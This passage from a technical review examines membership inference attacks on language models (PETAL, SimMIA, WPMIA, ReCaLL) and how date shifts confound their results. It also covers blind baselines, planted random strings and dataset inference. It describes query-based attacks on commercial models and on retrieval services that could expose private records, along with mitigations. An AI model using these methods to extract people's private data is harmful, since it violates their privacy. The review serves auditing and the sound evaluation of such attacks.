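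However, some of this success may come from the open model. In the published algorithm, the tester fits a new line for each text. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its points, so the estimated average log-likelihood equals

$$LL_{\text{open}}(x)+\beta\left(\bar s_{\text{target}}-\bar s_{\text{open}}\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the average similarity for each model. The first term is the open model's own score for the text and has nothing to do with the target. If the members in a test are simply easier to predict, this term alone can separate them from the non-members. The Wikipedia results give some reason for concern. Subtracting the perplexity of GPT-2 XL, the open model in these experiments, lowered the perplexity attack's AUC on Pythia-6.9B from 0.64 to 0.50. A tester who uses PETAL should therefore also report the AUC of the open model alone.

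### SimMIA and WPMIA: several samples for every word

SimMIA and WPMIA sample the next word several times at each position. They count words, not tokens, so the tester doesn't need to know how the target divides text into tokens. Chat models normally answer a prompt instead of continuing it, so the tester instructs them to return only the next word or punctuation mark.

The two methods give different amounts of credit for similar words. SimMIA uses $(\cos+1)/2$, where $\cos$ is the cosine between the embeddings of the true word and the sampled word. WPMIA, from Niu and colleagues, uses what they call a semantic kernel:

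$$K_\tau(x_i,\hat x)=\exp\left(\frac{\cos(e(x_i),e(\hat x))-1}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $e$ gives the embedding of a word, and $\tau$ controls how fast the credit falls as the words become less similar. An exact match always gets a credit of 1.

Suppose a tester wants the probability of "Tuesday" after "Mayor Quill resigned on" and draws ten samples. The cosines are invented, and $\tau$ is 0.1, which Niu and colleagues also used with ten samples.

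| Sampled word | Times | Cosine with "Tuesday" | SimMIA credit | WPMIA credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5 | 0.85 | 0.925 | 0.223 |
| Friday | 3 | 0.80 | 0.900 | 0.135 |
| live | 2 | 0.10 | 0.550 | 0.0001 |
| Average of the ten | | | 0.843 | 0.152 |

The exact count is zero, so its logarithm is −18.4 after adding $10^{-8}$. WPMIA's kernel estimate is 0.152, and its logarithm is −1.88. If one "Monday" had been "Tuesday", the logarithm of the exact count would have changed by 16.1 and that of the kernel estimate by only 0.41. SimMIA's credit is less informative because even the unrelated word "live" gets more than half of the maximum.

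Because of the smoothing, the figure of 0.152 measures how often the model produces words like "Tuesday" rather than the probability of "Tuesday" itself. If training only shifted some probability from "Monday" to "Tuesday", the kernel would hide part of the change. Niu and colleagues therefore counted only exact matches for numbers in mathematics problems, where 7 is not nearly correct if the answer is 8.

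WPMIA then averages the logarithms over the text's $L$ words:

$$A_0=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\left(\epsilon+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}K_\tau(x_i,\hat x_{i,j})\right),$$

where $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ and $\hat x_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th word sampled at position $i$. The tester repeats the whole procedure twice more, once with several known non-members in front of the text and once with several known members. This extends ReCaLL, which uses only non-members. The final score is

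$$S(x)=\frac{A_{\text{non}}-A_{\text{mem}}}{A_0},$$

where $A_{\text{non}}$ and $A_{\text{mem}}$ are the averages with the non-member and member prefixes. A higher score suggests membership. Suppose a text has an average of −2.0 without a prefix, −2.4 after non-members and −1.9 after members. Its score is (−2.4 + 1.9)/−2.0 = 0.25. Another text also starts at −2.0 but has −2.1 after non-members and −2.2 after members, so its score is −0.05.

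SimMIA uses only a non-member prefix and computes a ratio for every word before averaging. In WPMIA, Niu and colleagues average before taking the ratio, because ratios of logarithms are unstable for words that are easy to predict. If a prefix lowers a word's probability from 0.99 to 0.97, the logarithm triples, from −0.010 to −0.030. A fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is a much bigger change in the model's prediction, but it multiplies the logarithm by only 1.3. When Niu and colleagues computed WPMIA's ratios word by word, its AUC on 32-word texts fell from 0.848 to 0.514.

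### Results on three commercial models

Niu and colleagues tested the methods on GPT-5-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten samples per word. The texts were a sample of 32-word passages from WikiMIA-25, a collection of Wikipedia texts that *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* introduced. The presumed members describe events that editors added in 2015 and 2016, and the non-members describe events from 2025, so some of the success may reflect this difference in date. The table gives AUCs:

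| Method | GPT-5-Chat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaMIA | 0.657 | 0.570 | 0.626 |
| PETAL | 0.780 | 0.671 | Not tested |
| SimMIA | 0.833 | 0.741 | 0.605 |
| SimMIA with exact matching | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.657 |
| WPMIA | 0.910 | 0.782 | 0.663 |

At a 5% false-positive rate, WPMIA detected 67.3% of members on GPT-5-Chat, 36.5% on Gemini and 22.1% on Claude. Setting texts aside for the prefixes left 113 members and 113 non-members. The AUC of 0.663 therefore has a standard error of about 0.04, and each detection rate depends on a threshold set by five or six non-members. WPMIA's lead over SimMIA with exact matching is too small to be good evidence that it is better, and SimMIA with exact matching detected more members on GPT-5-Chat (73.3%).

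The figures for Claude are especially uncertain. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* reports an AUC of 0.867 for SimMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, but Niu and colleagues got 0.605 when they reran it. The choice of prefix texts might explain the difference, because SimMIA's results vary with them. At 0.262, the difference is too large for sampling error to be a plausible explanation.

All three models date from 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer ones. The figures may not apply to the newer models, particularly those that always reason before answering. Such a model would generate hidden text before every sampled word, which would raise the cost and could change which words it returns.

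Token probabilities would still help where a service offers them. On GPT-4.1 mini, SimMIA's AUC was 0.853 from text alone, 0.870 when the tester also knew how the model divides text into tokens, and 0.937 with the log-probabilities of the generated tokens.

### How much the prefixes contribute

Niu and colleagues also tested WPMIA on Pythia-6.9B, with 100 samples per word. The texts came from WikiMIA, an older test set that also separates members from non-members by date.

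| Score | 32 words | 64 words | 128 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, from true token probabilities | 0.635 | 0.600 | 0.652 |
| Exact matching, no prefix | 0.599 | 0.580 | 0.651 |
| Semantic kernel, no prefix | 0.588 | 0.554 | 0.620 |
| Semantic kernel, non-member prefix | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Exact matching, both prefixes | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.755 |
| Semantic kernel, both prefixes (WPMIA) | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.847 |

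The first two rows show that simple counts from repeated samples achieve an AUC close to that of the true loss, and practically equal to it for 128-word texts. But the true loss is a weak score, so a tester who recovers it gains little. The semantic kernel doesn't help without prefixes, and most of WPMIA's success comes from adding them.

The prefixes must also be correctly labelled and similar to the texts under test. Each prefix in the next table contained seven texts, and the AUCs are for 32-word passages:

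| Prefix texts | AUC |
|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 0.848 |
| One text swapped between the two prefixes | 0.798 |
| Three texts swapped | 0.487 |
| Correctly labelled, but from GitHub | 0.565 |
| Synthetic | 0.753 |

The method did no better than guessing when three texts were swapped, even though eight of the fourteen texts were still in the correct prefix. SimMIA is similarly sensitive, and its AUC fell to between 0.497 and 0.597 when the non-members came from other datasets.

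Niu and colleagues rightly take these results as evidence that the method needs a real contrast between members and non-members, but that contrast may be in the age of the texts rather than in whether the model trained on them. The member prefix consists of older texts and the non-member prefix of newer ones. An older passage may be easier to predict after other older passages because they resemble it, whether or not the model trained on it. A score that measured only this resemblance would also fail with swapped labels or with GitHub files.

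Results on the Pile are less dramatic. Niu and colleagues tested WPMIA on MIMIR, which Duan and colleagues built from the Pile, using a version whose non-members overlap little with the training data. WPMIA averaged 0.711 to 0.734 across four Pythia models, slightly below the 0.722 to 0.744 for the true loss. A tester with only text can therefore nearly match one with token probabilities. But Duan and colleagues' loss attack was close to chance on the unfiltered Pile, and WPMIA would probably do little better.

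An outside tester also has to find texts for the prefixes. Documents that the tester has just written can safely be used as non-members. Known members are harder to get, because few developers publish their training data. Niu and colleagues suggest public texts that developers commonly use, such as old Wikipedia articles. The synthetic prefixes in the table avoid the problem. A language model writes the non-members, and the target model completes descriptions of well-known events to produce texts that serve as members.

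### The cost in queries and money

WPMIA samples $M$ words at each position under three conditions: no prefix, a non-member prefix and a member prefix. The 240 passages from WikiMIA-25 contain 7,898 word positions, so ten samples require

$$3\times10\times7{,}898=236{,}940$$

queries per model, or almost 1,000 for each 32-word passage. Niu and colleagues paid $78.00 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, $240.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $266.80 for GPT-5-Chat. That is between $0.33 and $1.11 per passage. A 1,000-word article would take about 30,000 queries.

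Ten samples are also too few for the best results. On Pythia-6.9B, the AUC for 32-word texts was 0.683 with ten samples, 0.809 with 50 and 0.845 with 100. Using 100 samples on the commercial models would have cost ten times as much, about $780 to $2,670 per model.

PETAL is far cheaper because it requests one token at each position and uses no prefixes. He et al. put the cost of testing a 128-token text on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct at $0.003. Scoring only the second half of each text lowered the AUC on Pythia-6.9B from 0.64 to 0.61. N-gram coverage uses the same number of queries for texts of any length, so a 1,000-word article still takes only 50 queries, although each reply is long.

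To compare methods fairly, Niu and colleagues gave each about the same number of generated tokens. With roughly 21,000 per text, the AUC was 0.507 for SaMIA, 0.712 for SimMIA and 0.846 for WPMIA. However, this comparison does not count input tokens. WPMIA sends about 200 words of prefix with two-thirds of its queries and gets one word back each time, while SaMIA sends half of a short text and has the model generate the other half.

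### Systems that retrieve examples into the prompt

The same techniques can reveal records that a model never trained on. Some services keep a private collection of examples and, for each user's question, add the most similar ones to the prompt for the model to imitate. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) tested whether a user can find out if a particular document, with its question and answer, is in such a collection. In a medical service, that could reveal a patient's diagnosis.

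Their first attack resembles PETAL. The tester sends longer and longer openings of the document, collects the next token each time and uses an open model to convert similarities into estimated log-probabilities. The second attack needs no other model. The tester asks the question with only the opening of the document and measures how similar the reply is to the known answer. If the complete document is in the collection, the service may retrieve it and answer correctly even when the opening doesn't contain the answer. Correct replies to short openings are the strongest evidence, so the attack weights the reply to an opening of $i$ words by $1/i$.

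Against the small open model Gemma 1.1 2B, the first attack had an AUC of 0.893 on news articles and the second had 0.887. The second detected 26.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The testers had only paraphrases of the articles. When they had the exact text, older attacks usually did better than both. Using only the first 10% of the openings lowered the AUC to 0.886 for the first attack and 0.798 for the second.

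These results are easier to trust than those on WikiMIA-25. Kulkarni and colleagues ran each query twice, with and without the record in the collection, so differences in date or style between texts can't explain the success. The task is easier than detecting training data because the model has the record in its prompt when it answers.

A service can block the first attack if it refuses to generate single tokens and combines the document and question itself. To weaken both attacks, Kulkarni and colleagues had the service answer each question several times with different retrieved examples, then write a final answer from the most frequent words. A private record then influences only one of the preliminary answers. In most cases, this reduced detection at low false-positive rates, by up to a factor of five.

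## Checking that a high score means membership

WPMIA's results on commercial models come from WikiMIA-25. Its members are passages added to Wikipedia in 2015 and 2016, and its non-members are passages added between March and September 2025. A model whose training data ends in 2024 will predict a passage about a 2025 election less accurately than one about a 2016 election, even if it trained on neither. Some of the names in the 2025 passage are new to it, while many other documents in its training data name the people in the 2016 passage. A high AUC on this test set could therefore come from membership, from the passages' age or from both.

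### The effect of a time gap

Duan and colleagues measured how much a time gap can add. They kept the Pythia models and the five scores that had done little better than chance, and changed only the non-members. The members were Wikipedia texts in the Pile, from before March 2020. In one test, the non-members were articles created from August 2023 onwards. In another, they came from the Pile's own held-out Wikipedia texts, but only those that shared at most 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. These are the AUCs for the model with 12 billion parameters:

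| Membership score | Ordinary held-out texts | Texts from August 2023 onwards | Held-out texts with little overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
| Loss minus the loss of a reference model | 0.579 | 0.796 | 0.677 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 0.524 | 0.607 | 0.631 |
| Loss compared with near-copies | 0.520 | 0.626 | 0.612 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.644 |

The model had the same weights in all three tests, so it had memorised the same amount in each. The non-members had become easier to recognise. On arXiv papers, the AUC also tended to rise as the gap widened.

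Duan and colleagues explain the effect of time through overlap. Newer articles mention new people and events, so they share fewer phrases with the training data. The average overlap fell from 39.3% for the ordinary held-out texts to 13.9% for the newer ones. (Elsewhere in the paper the first figure is 32.5%, but the fall is large either way.)

The overlap filter had an even stronger effect on other sources, raising the AUC of the plain loss from 0.506 to 0.780 on PubMed Central and from 0.527 to 0.787 on arXiv. Duan and colleagues advise against building test sets this way, because the filter keeps the non-members that least resemble the training data and leaves the members as they are. Nevertheless, SimMIA and WPMIA use texts filtered this way in their MIMIR tests. For Pythia-6.9B, the plain loss has an AUC of 0.776 on the filtered PubMed Central texts, compared with 0.504 on the unfiltered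 ones. A higher AUC in one paper than in another could therefore come from an easier test rather than a better attack.

### Baselines that never query a model

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to separate members from non-members using three simple kinds of baseline that don't use the target model. The first searches a text for dates and labels it a member if the latest is early enough. The second trains a bag-of-words classifier on 80% of the texts to learn which words are typical of members, then tests it on the rest. The third picks out words and short phrases that are common in members and rare in non-members, and labels any text that contains one a member.

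On WikiMIA, whose members predate 2017 and whose non-members date from 2023 or later, checking dates was enough to identify 52.3% of members at a 5% false-positive rate. The best published attack had identified 43.2%. The bag-of-words classifier reached 94.7%. Das and colleagues beat the published attacks on all eight test sets they examined, including these five:

| Test set | Members and non-members | Measure | Best published attack | Baseline without a model |
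|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Events before 2017; events from 2023 onwards | Detection at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised; books from 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| arXiv, long period | All papers before March 2023; papers from that month | Detection at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, two months | Papers from February 2023; papers from March 2023 | Detection at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
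| LAION-MI | English image captions; captions translated into English | Detection at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |

The two groups of captions in LAION-MI were carefully matched and looked alike on average, but a few captions still contained telltale characters, which is enough to identify some members with few false alarms. Text written only a month apart can also differ detectably. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain "GPT-4" or a marker from one conference's template. In that one-month comparison, though, the baseline beats the attack only slightly, and neither detects much.

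Das and colleagues conclude that such evaluations provide no information about leakage from the model. When a baseline is strong on a test set, an attack's score on that set isn't evidence of whether the attack detected membership, because it could have detected only dates or some membership as well.

The problem affected much of the field. *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) counted at least ten new attacks on language models in 2024. Most recent studies had tested their attacks on members and non-members that researchers chose after the model's release. Meeus and colleagues ran a bag-of-words classifier on six such datasets, which more than ten papers had used, and it often had a higher AUC than the attacks. They also warn that filtering may have introduced a shift between members and non-members in MIMIR, which started from a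 random split.

Audio models show the same pattern. In *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) attacked Audio Flamingo 3 using LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech, and reached an AUC of 0.938. A baseline classifier that used only acoustic features, such as pitch and loudness, reached 0.998. Its scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the attack's, so the two tended to rank the same recordings highly. On two datasets where the baselines were close to chance, the attack's AUC was only 0.519 and 0.524. Computing this correlation takes little extra work once a tester has run the baseline, and a high value suggests that the attack relies on the same differences as the baseline.

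### Whether prefixes teach the model the date

SimMIA and WPMIA take their prefixes from the same date-split pools as the texts under test, so the prefixes could add to the effect of age.

Results for ReCaLL, which also uses a non-member prefix, suggest that this happens. The comparison in *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* covers these three Wikipedia test sets, with AUCs for Pythia-6.9B:

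| Test set | Time gap | Plain loss | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32 words | Six years | 0.635 | 0.861 |
| WikiMIA-25, 32 words | Eight years | 0.730 | 0.961 |
| Wikipedia texts in MIMIR | None | 0.664 | 0.652 |

The prefix helps a lot when the two groups differ in date, but it doesn't help when they come from the same period. The MIMIR texts also differ in length and in how they were selected, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

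A direct experiment would vary date and membership separately. The tester would keep WPMIA's prefixes from the date-split pools and run the method on three pairs of text collections:

| Texts to separate | AUC if the score detects only membership | AUC if it detects only date |
|---|---|---|
| Members and non-members from the same period | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older and newer texts, all non-members | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
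| Older and newer texts, all members | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |

The Pile's random split supplies the first pair for Pythia. The second pair can be the Pile's held-out Wikipedia texts and passages about 2025. Outdated test sets could supply the third. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* rejects WikiMIA-24 for Gemini 2.0 Flash because the model had probably trained on both halves, but this control requires a model that has done so. The third pair is the least well controlled, because a model may have seen more copies of older texts and memorised them better.

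### A procedure for a fair test

These problems suggest the following procedure:

1. **Remove near-duplicates first.** The tester searches the whole collection for texts that share long passages and keeps one from each group. Doing this before the split affects members and non-members equally, whereas filtering only the non-members creates a shift.
2. **Split at random before training.** A developer can hold back a random part of the data. An outsider can use a model with a published random split, such as Pythia, or fine-tune an open model on a random half of a dataset. Results from fine-tuning don't carry over to pre-training.
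3. **Run a baseline without the model.** Its AUC should be close to 0.5, and its detection rate at a low false-positive rate should be close to that rate. The second check matters because averages can hide a few obvious cases, as in LAION-MI.
4. **Set the threshold on separate non-members.** They should come from the same source as the candidates and take no further part in the test.
5. **Report intervals.** Every detection rate and false-positive rate needs one.
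6. **Plant random texts.** This option is open to anyone who controls what they publish, and it gives the strongest evidence about a model trained by someone else.

The fourth step needs fresh data for every model and source. In *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) ran 5,760 experiments for most of the methods, across different sources, text lengths and model sizes. The best threshold changed with the source and the model's size, and sometimes varied within a single source. A threshold from one paper is therefore unlikely to suit another tester's model.

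Small samples make the threshold uncertain even when everything else is right. In the WikiMIA-25 sample of 120 non-members, a 5% false-positive rate means six texts, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 2% to 11%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 non-members with no false positives.

### How often a flagged text is a member

Even with an accurate false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right depends on how many of the candidates are members. Take the rates that Niu and colleagues report for WPMIA on Claude Haiku 4.5, 22.1% of members detected at 5% false positives. With 10,000 candidates, they would give:

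| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 1,105 | 250 | 82% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 221 | 450 | 33% |
| 100 (1%) | 22 | 495 | 4% |

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by 22.1/5, or about 4.4, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 99 become 4.4 to 99, so a flagged text is still almost certainly a non-member.

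These rates also have sampling error. The 22.1% comes from 25 of 113 members, which gives an interval of about 15% to 31%. If the actual false-positive rate were 11% instead of 5%, the share of correct flags in the first row would fall from 82% to 67%.

A worse problem is that the 5% rate comes from passages about events in 2025, while a tester will usually ask about older texts. If the score partly measures age, it will flag far more than 5% of older non-members. Duan and colleagues found that tests with thresholds set on newer non-members detect a time gap instead of membership.

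### Why an ordinary test can't prove training on a text

An author who sues a developer has to convince a judge that the developer used the author's work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an ordinary membership test can't prove this, however good it becomes, because nobody can measure its false-positive rate for the work in question.

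They define that rate with a thought experiment. A developer has collected the text and flips a coin to decide whether to delete it before training. The false-positive rate is the probability that the test flags the text if the developer deleted it. To measure this probability, the text's author would have to train the model many times without the text, but the author doesn't know what else is in the training data and couldn't afford the training.

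Testers usually run the test on other texts that the model can't have trained on and count the false positives. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this method greatly underestimates the false-positive rate for the author's text. Suppose a model that hasn't trained on that text has a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on chance events during training. Its loss on other unseen texts is always 1. A test that flags losses below 0.5 never flags the other texts, so its measured false-positive rate is 0%, although the real rate for the author's text is 50%.

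The example is extreme, but Hayes and colleagues retrained a model with different random seeds and found that chance in training does change real answers. Distribution shift adds to the problem because the other texts are often newer than the author's.

Meeus and colleagues suggest reducing the shift by comparing texts from just before and just after the end of the training data. Zhang and colleagues reply that this helps only authors who published around that time. The developer may also have stated the wrong cutoff or collected some sources much earlier. If a model's newest data is from February 2023 but its newest arXiv papers are from 2022, the February arXiv papers assumed to be members are all non-members.

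Another approach compares a published text with unpublished alternatives, such as earlier drafts. But a final version usually differs in quality from a draft, and publishing a text changes what the rest of the web contains. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A developer then removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model will still assign the text a higher probability with "Harry Potter" than with "Leo Osborne", because it trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. The test would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the books.

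### Planted random texts

Zhang and colleagues' main solution is for the author to do the randomising before publication:

1. The author draws one string at random from a set of $N$ possible strings, such as random identification numbers, and hides it in a web page where a crawler will collect it but readers won't notice it.
2. After the model's release, the author computes the model's loss on all $N$ strings and ranks them from lowest to highest.
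3. If the planted string is among the first $k$, the author concludes that the model trained on it.

The false-positive rate is then at most $k/N$. If the model did not train on the planted string, the model does not depend on which string the author drew. Only $k$ strings can occupy the first $k$ places, so a random draw has at most a $k/N$ chance of being one of them. With 10,000 possible strings and $k=10$, the rate is at most 0.1%. The author does not need to retrain the model or know the other training data.

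The guarantee fails if people copy the string elsewhere, so it should be meaningless and hidden. The author should also deposit the string with a third party before the model's release. Otherwise, the developer could object that the author chose it after seeing the ranking.

A test with a low false-positive rate can still miss text the model trained on. A model that trains on a string once may barely raise its probability, and the developer's software may strip hidden text from web pages. Planting a different string in each of many pages helps. If a model trained on none of 20 planted strings, each has at most a 50% chance of ranking in the top half of its own set, and the chance that 17 or more do so is at most about 0.13%. Faint signals from many pages can therefore add up to strong evidence without a matched set of non-members. The method can't test works published without planted strings.

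Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of evidence. An author can publish watermarked text, in which a random key makes some words slightly more frequent, and later check whether a model's output favours the same words. Or the author can get the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt. The second method can be used on texts that are already public, but models reproduce few of the texts they trained on.

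### Testing a whole dataset

*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), by Maini and colleagues, tests whether a whole dataset, rather than a single text, was used to train a model. The owner provides a sample of the suspect data and a validation set that the developer can't have seen, and an arbiter checks that both come from the same distribution. The arbiter then computes many membership scores for each text, combines them and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts look more like training data than the validation texts do.

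With 1,000 texts, the method distinguished the Pile's training data from its validation data on the largest Pythia model, always with a p-value below 0.1. When Maini and colleagues compared two sets of validation data, the p-value was always above 0.1, so there were no false alarms. But 0.1 is a lenient threshold, because it allows a false alarm in one test out of ten even when the sets are perfectly matched.

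Pooling scores across many texts makes a weak membership signal easier to detect, but it also makes a distribution shift easier to mistake for membership. Suppose the suspect texts score 0.05 standard deviations higher than the comparison texts because of their style. With 1,000 texts in each set, the difference is 1.1 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With 10,000 in each, it is 3.5 standard errors and looks like strong evidence that the model was trained on the suspect texts.

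*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks. If the organisers use the benchmark's test questions as the validation set for its training questions, any difference between the two sets can cause a false positive. A newer version of the method generates synthetic validation texts to match the suspect data. The tester has to show that the synthetic texts do match, because machine-written text may be easier or harder for a model to predict than human writing.

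Zhou and colleagues compare the suspect model with reference models, so they don't need a validation set. But the reference models only approximate how the suspect model would behave if it had been trained without the dataset, so the method doesn't fully answer Zhang and colleagues' objection.

### Testing for a person or organisation

*Have You Ever Seen Them?* tests whether a model trained on any information about a particular person or organisation. The tester gives the model a name and a list of related names as clues, asks who or what the name refers to, and repeats the question with variations, such as a different order of clues. If the answers agree, a classifier is more likely to call the person or organisation a member. The best version had an AUC of 0.97 for people on OpenLLaMA-7B.

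The paper argues that this reduces distribution shift, because names are short and appear in many documents. But its test set has a different shift. The members are real people, each with 20 clues from a single Wikipedia page. The non-members are invented people whose names combine halves of two real names, and whose 20 clues come from 20 different pages. A model could give consistent answers for members simply because their clues belong together. A fairer test would use real people who are absent from the training data as non-members, with equally coherent clues.

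This kind of test also can't support a claim that a model was trained on a particular document. A model may have learned about a novelist from newspapers without training on any of the novels. Someone worried about their privacy may not care where the model learned about them.

### Whether a paraphrase counts as a member

The usual definition of membership requires an exact match, but Duan and colleagues question whether that is what auditors care about. If a model was trained on "Product launch in Q2, 2025", someone who confirms "Q2 2025 release" has learned the secret, even though the second text is technically a non-member.

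They tested how existing scores treat such cases by replacing 5% of the tokens in members with similar ones. At thresholds that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members, the plain loss flagged only 2.3% of the altered members on Wikipedia and 2.5% on arXiv. The score that uses a reference model flagged 8.2% and 4.0%. When they instead replaced a single token at random, both scores flagged fewer than 1%. The altered members looked less like training data than texts the model had never trained on, probably because the replacements made them less natural. A fluent paraphrase might score differently.

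In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) report the opposite error, that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. In their example, an auditor accuses a company of using sensitive records, and the company discredits the auditor by showing how often the attack wrongly flags similar records. They conclude that attacks can identify a group of similar records that a model has memorised, but can't identify which of them it trained on.

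Duan and colleagues would count some of those similar records as leaks, while Rezaei and Liu count them as false positives. The right definition depends on the purpose of the test. A copyright claim usually concerns a particular text, so flagging a paraphrase is an error, but a privacy audit concerns the information, so the test should catch paraphrases too. A benchmark organiser may care about both exact copies and paraphrases, since a reworded question can give away the answer. Testers should choose the definition before they run the test and report results for exact copies, close paraphrases and unrelated texts separately.
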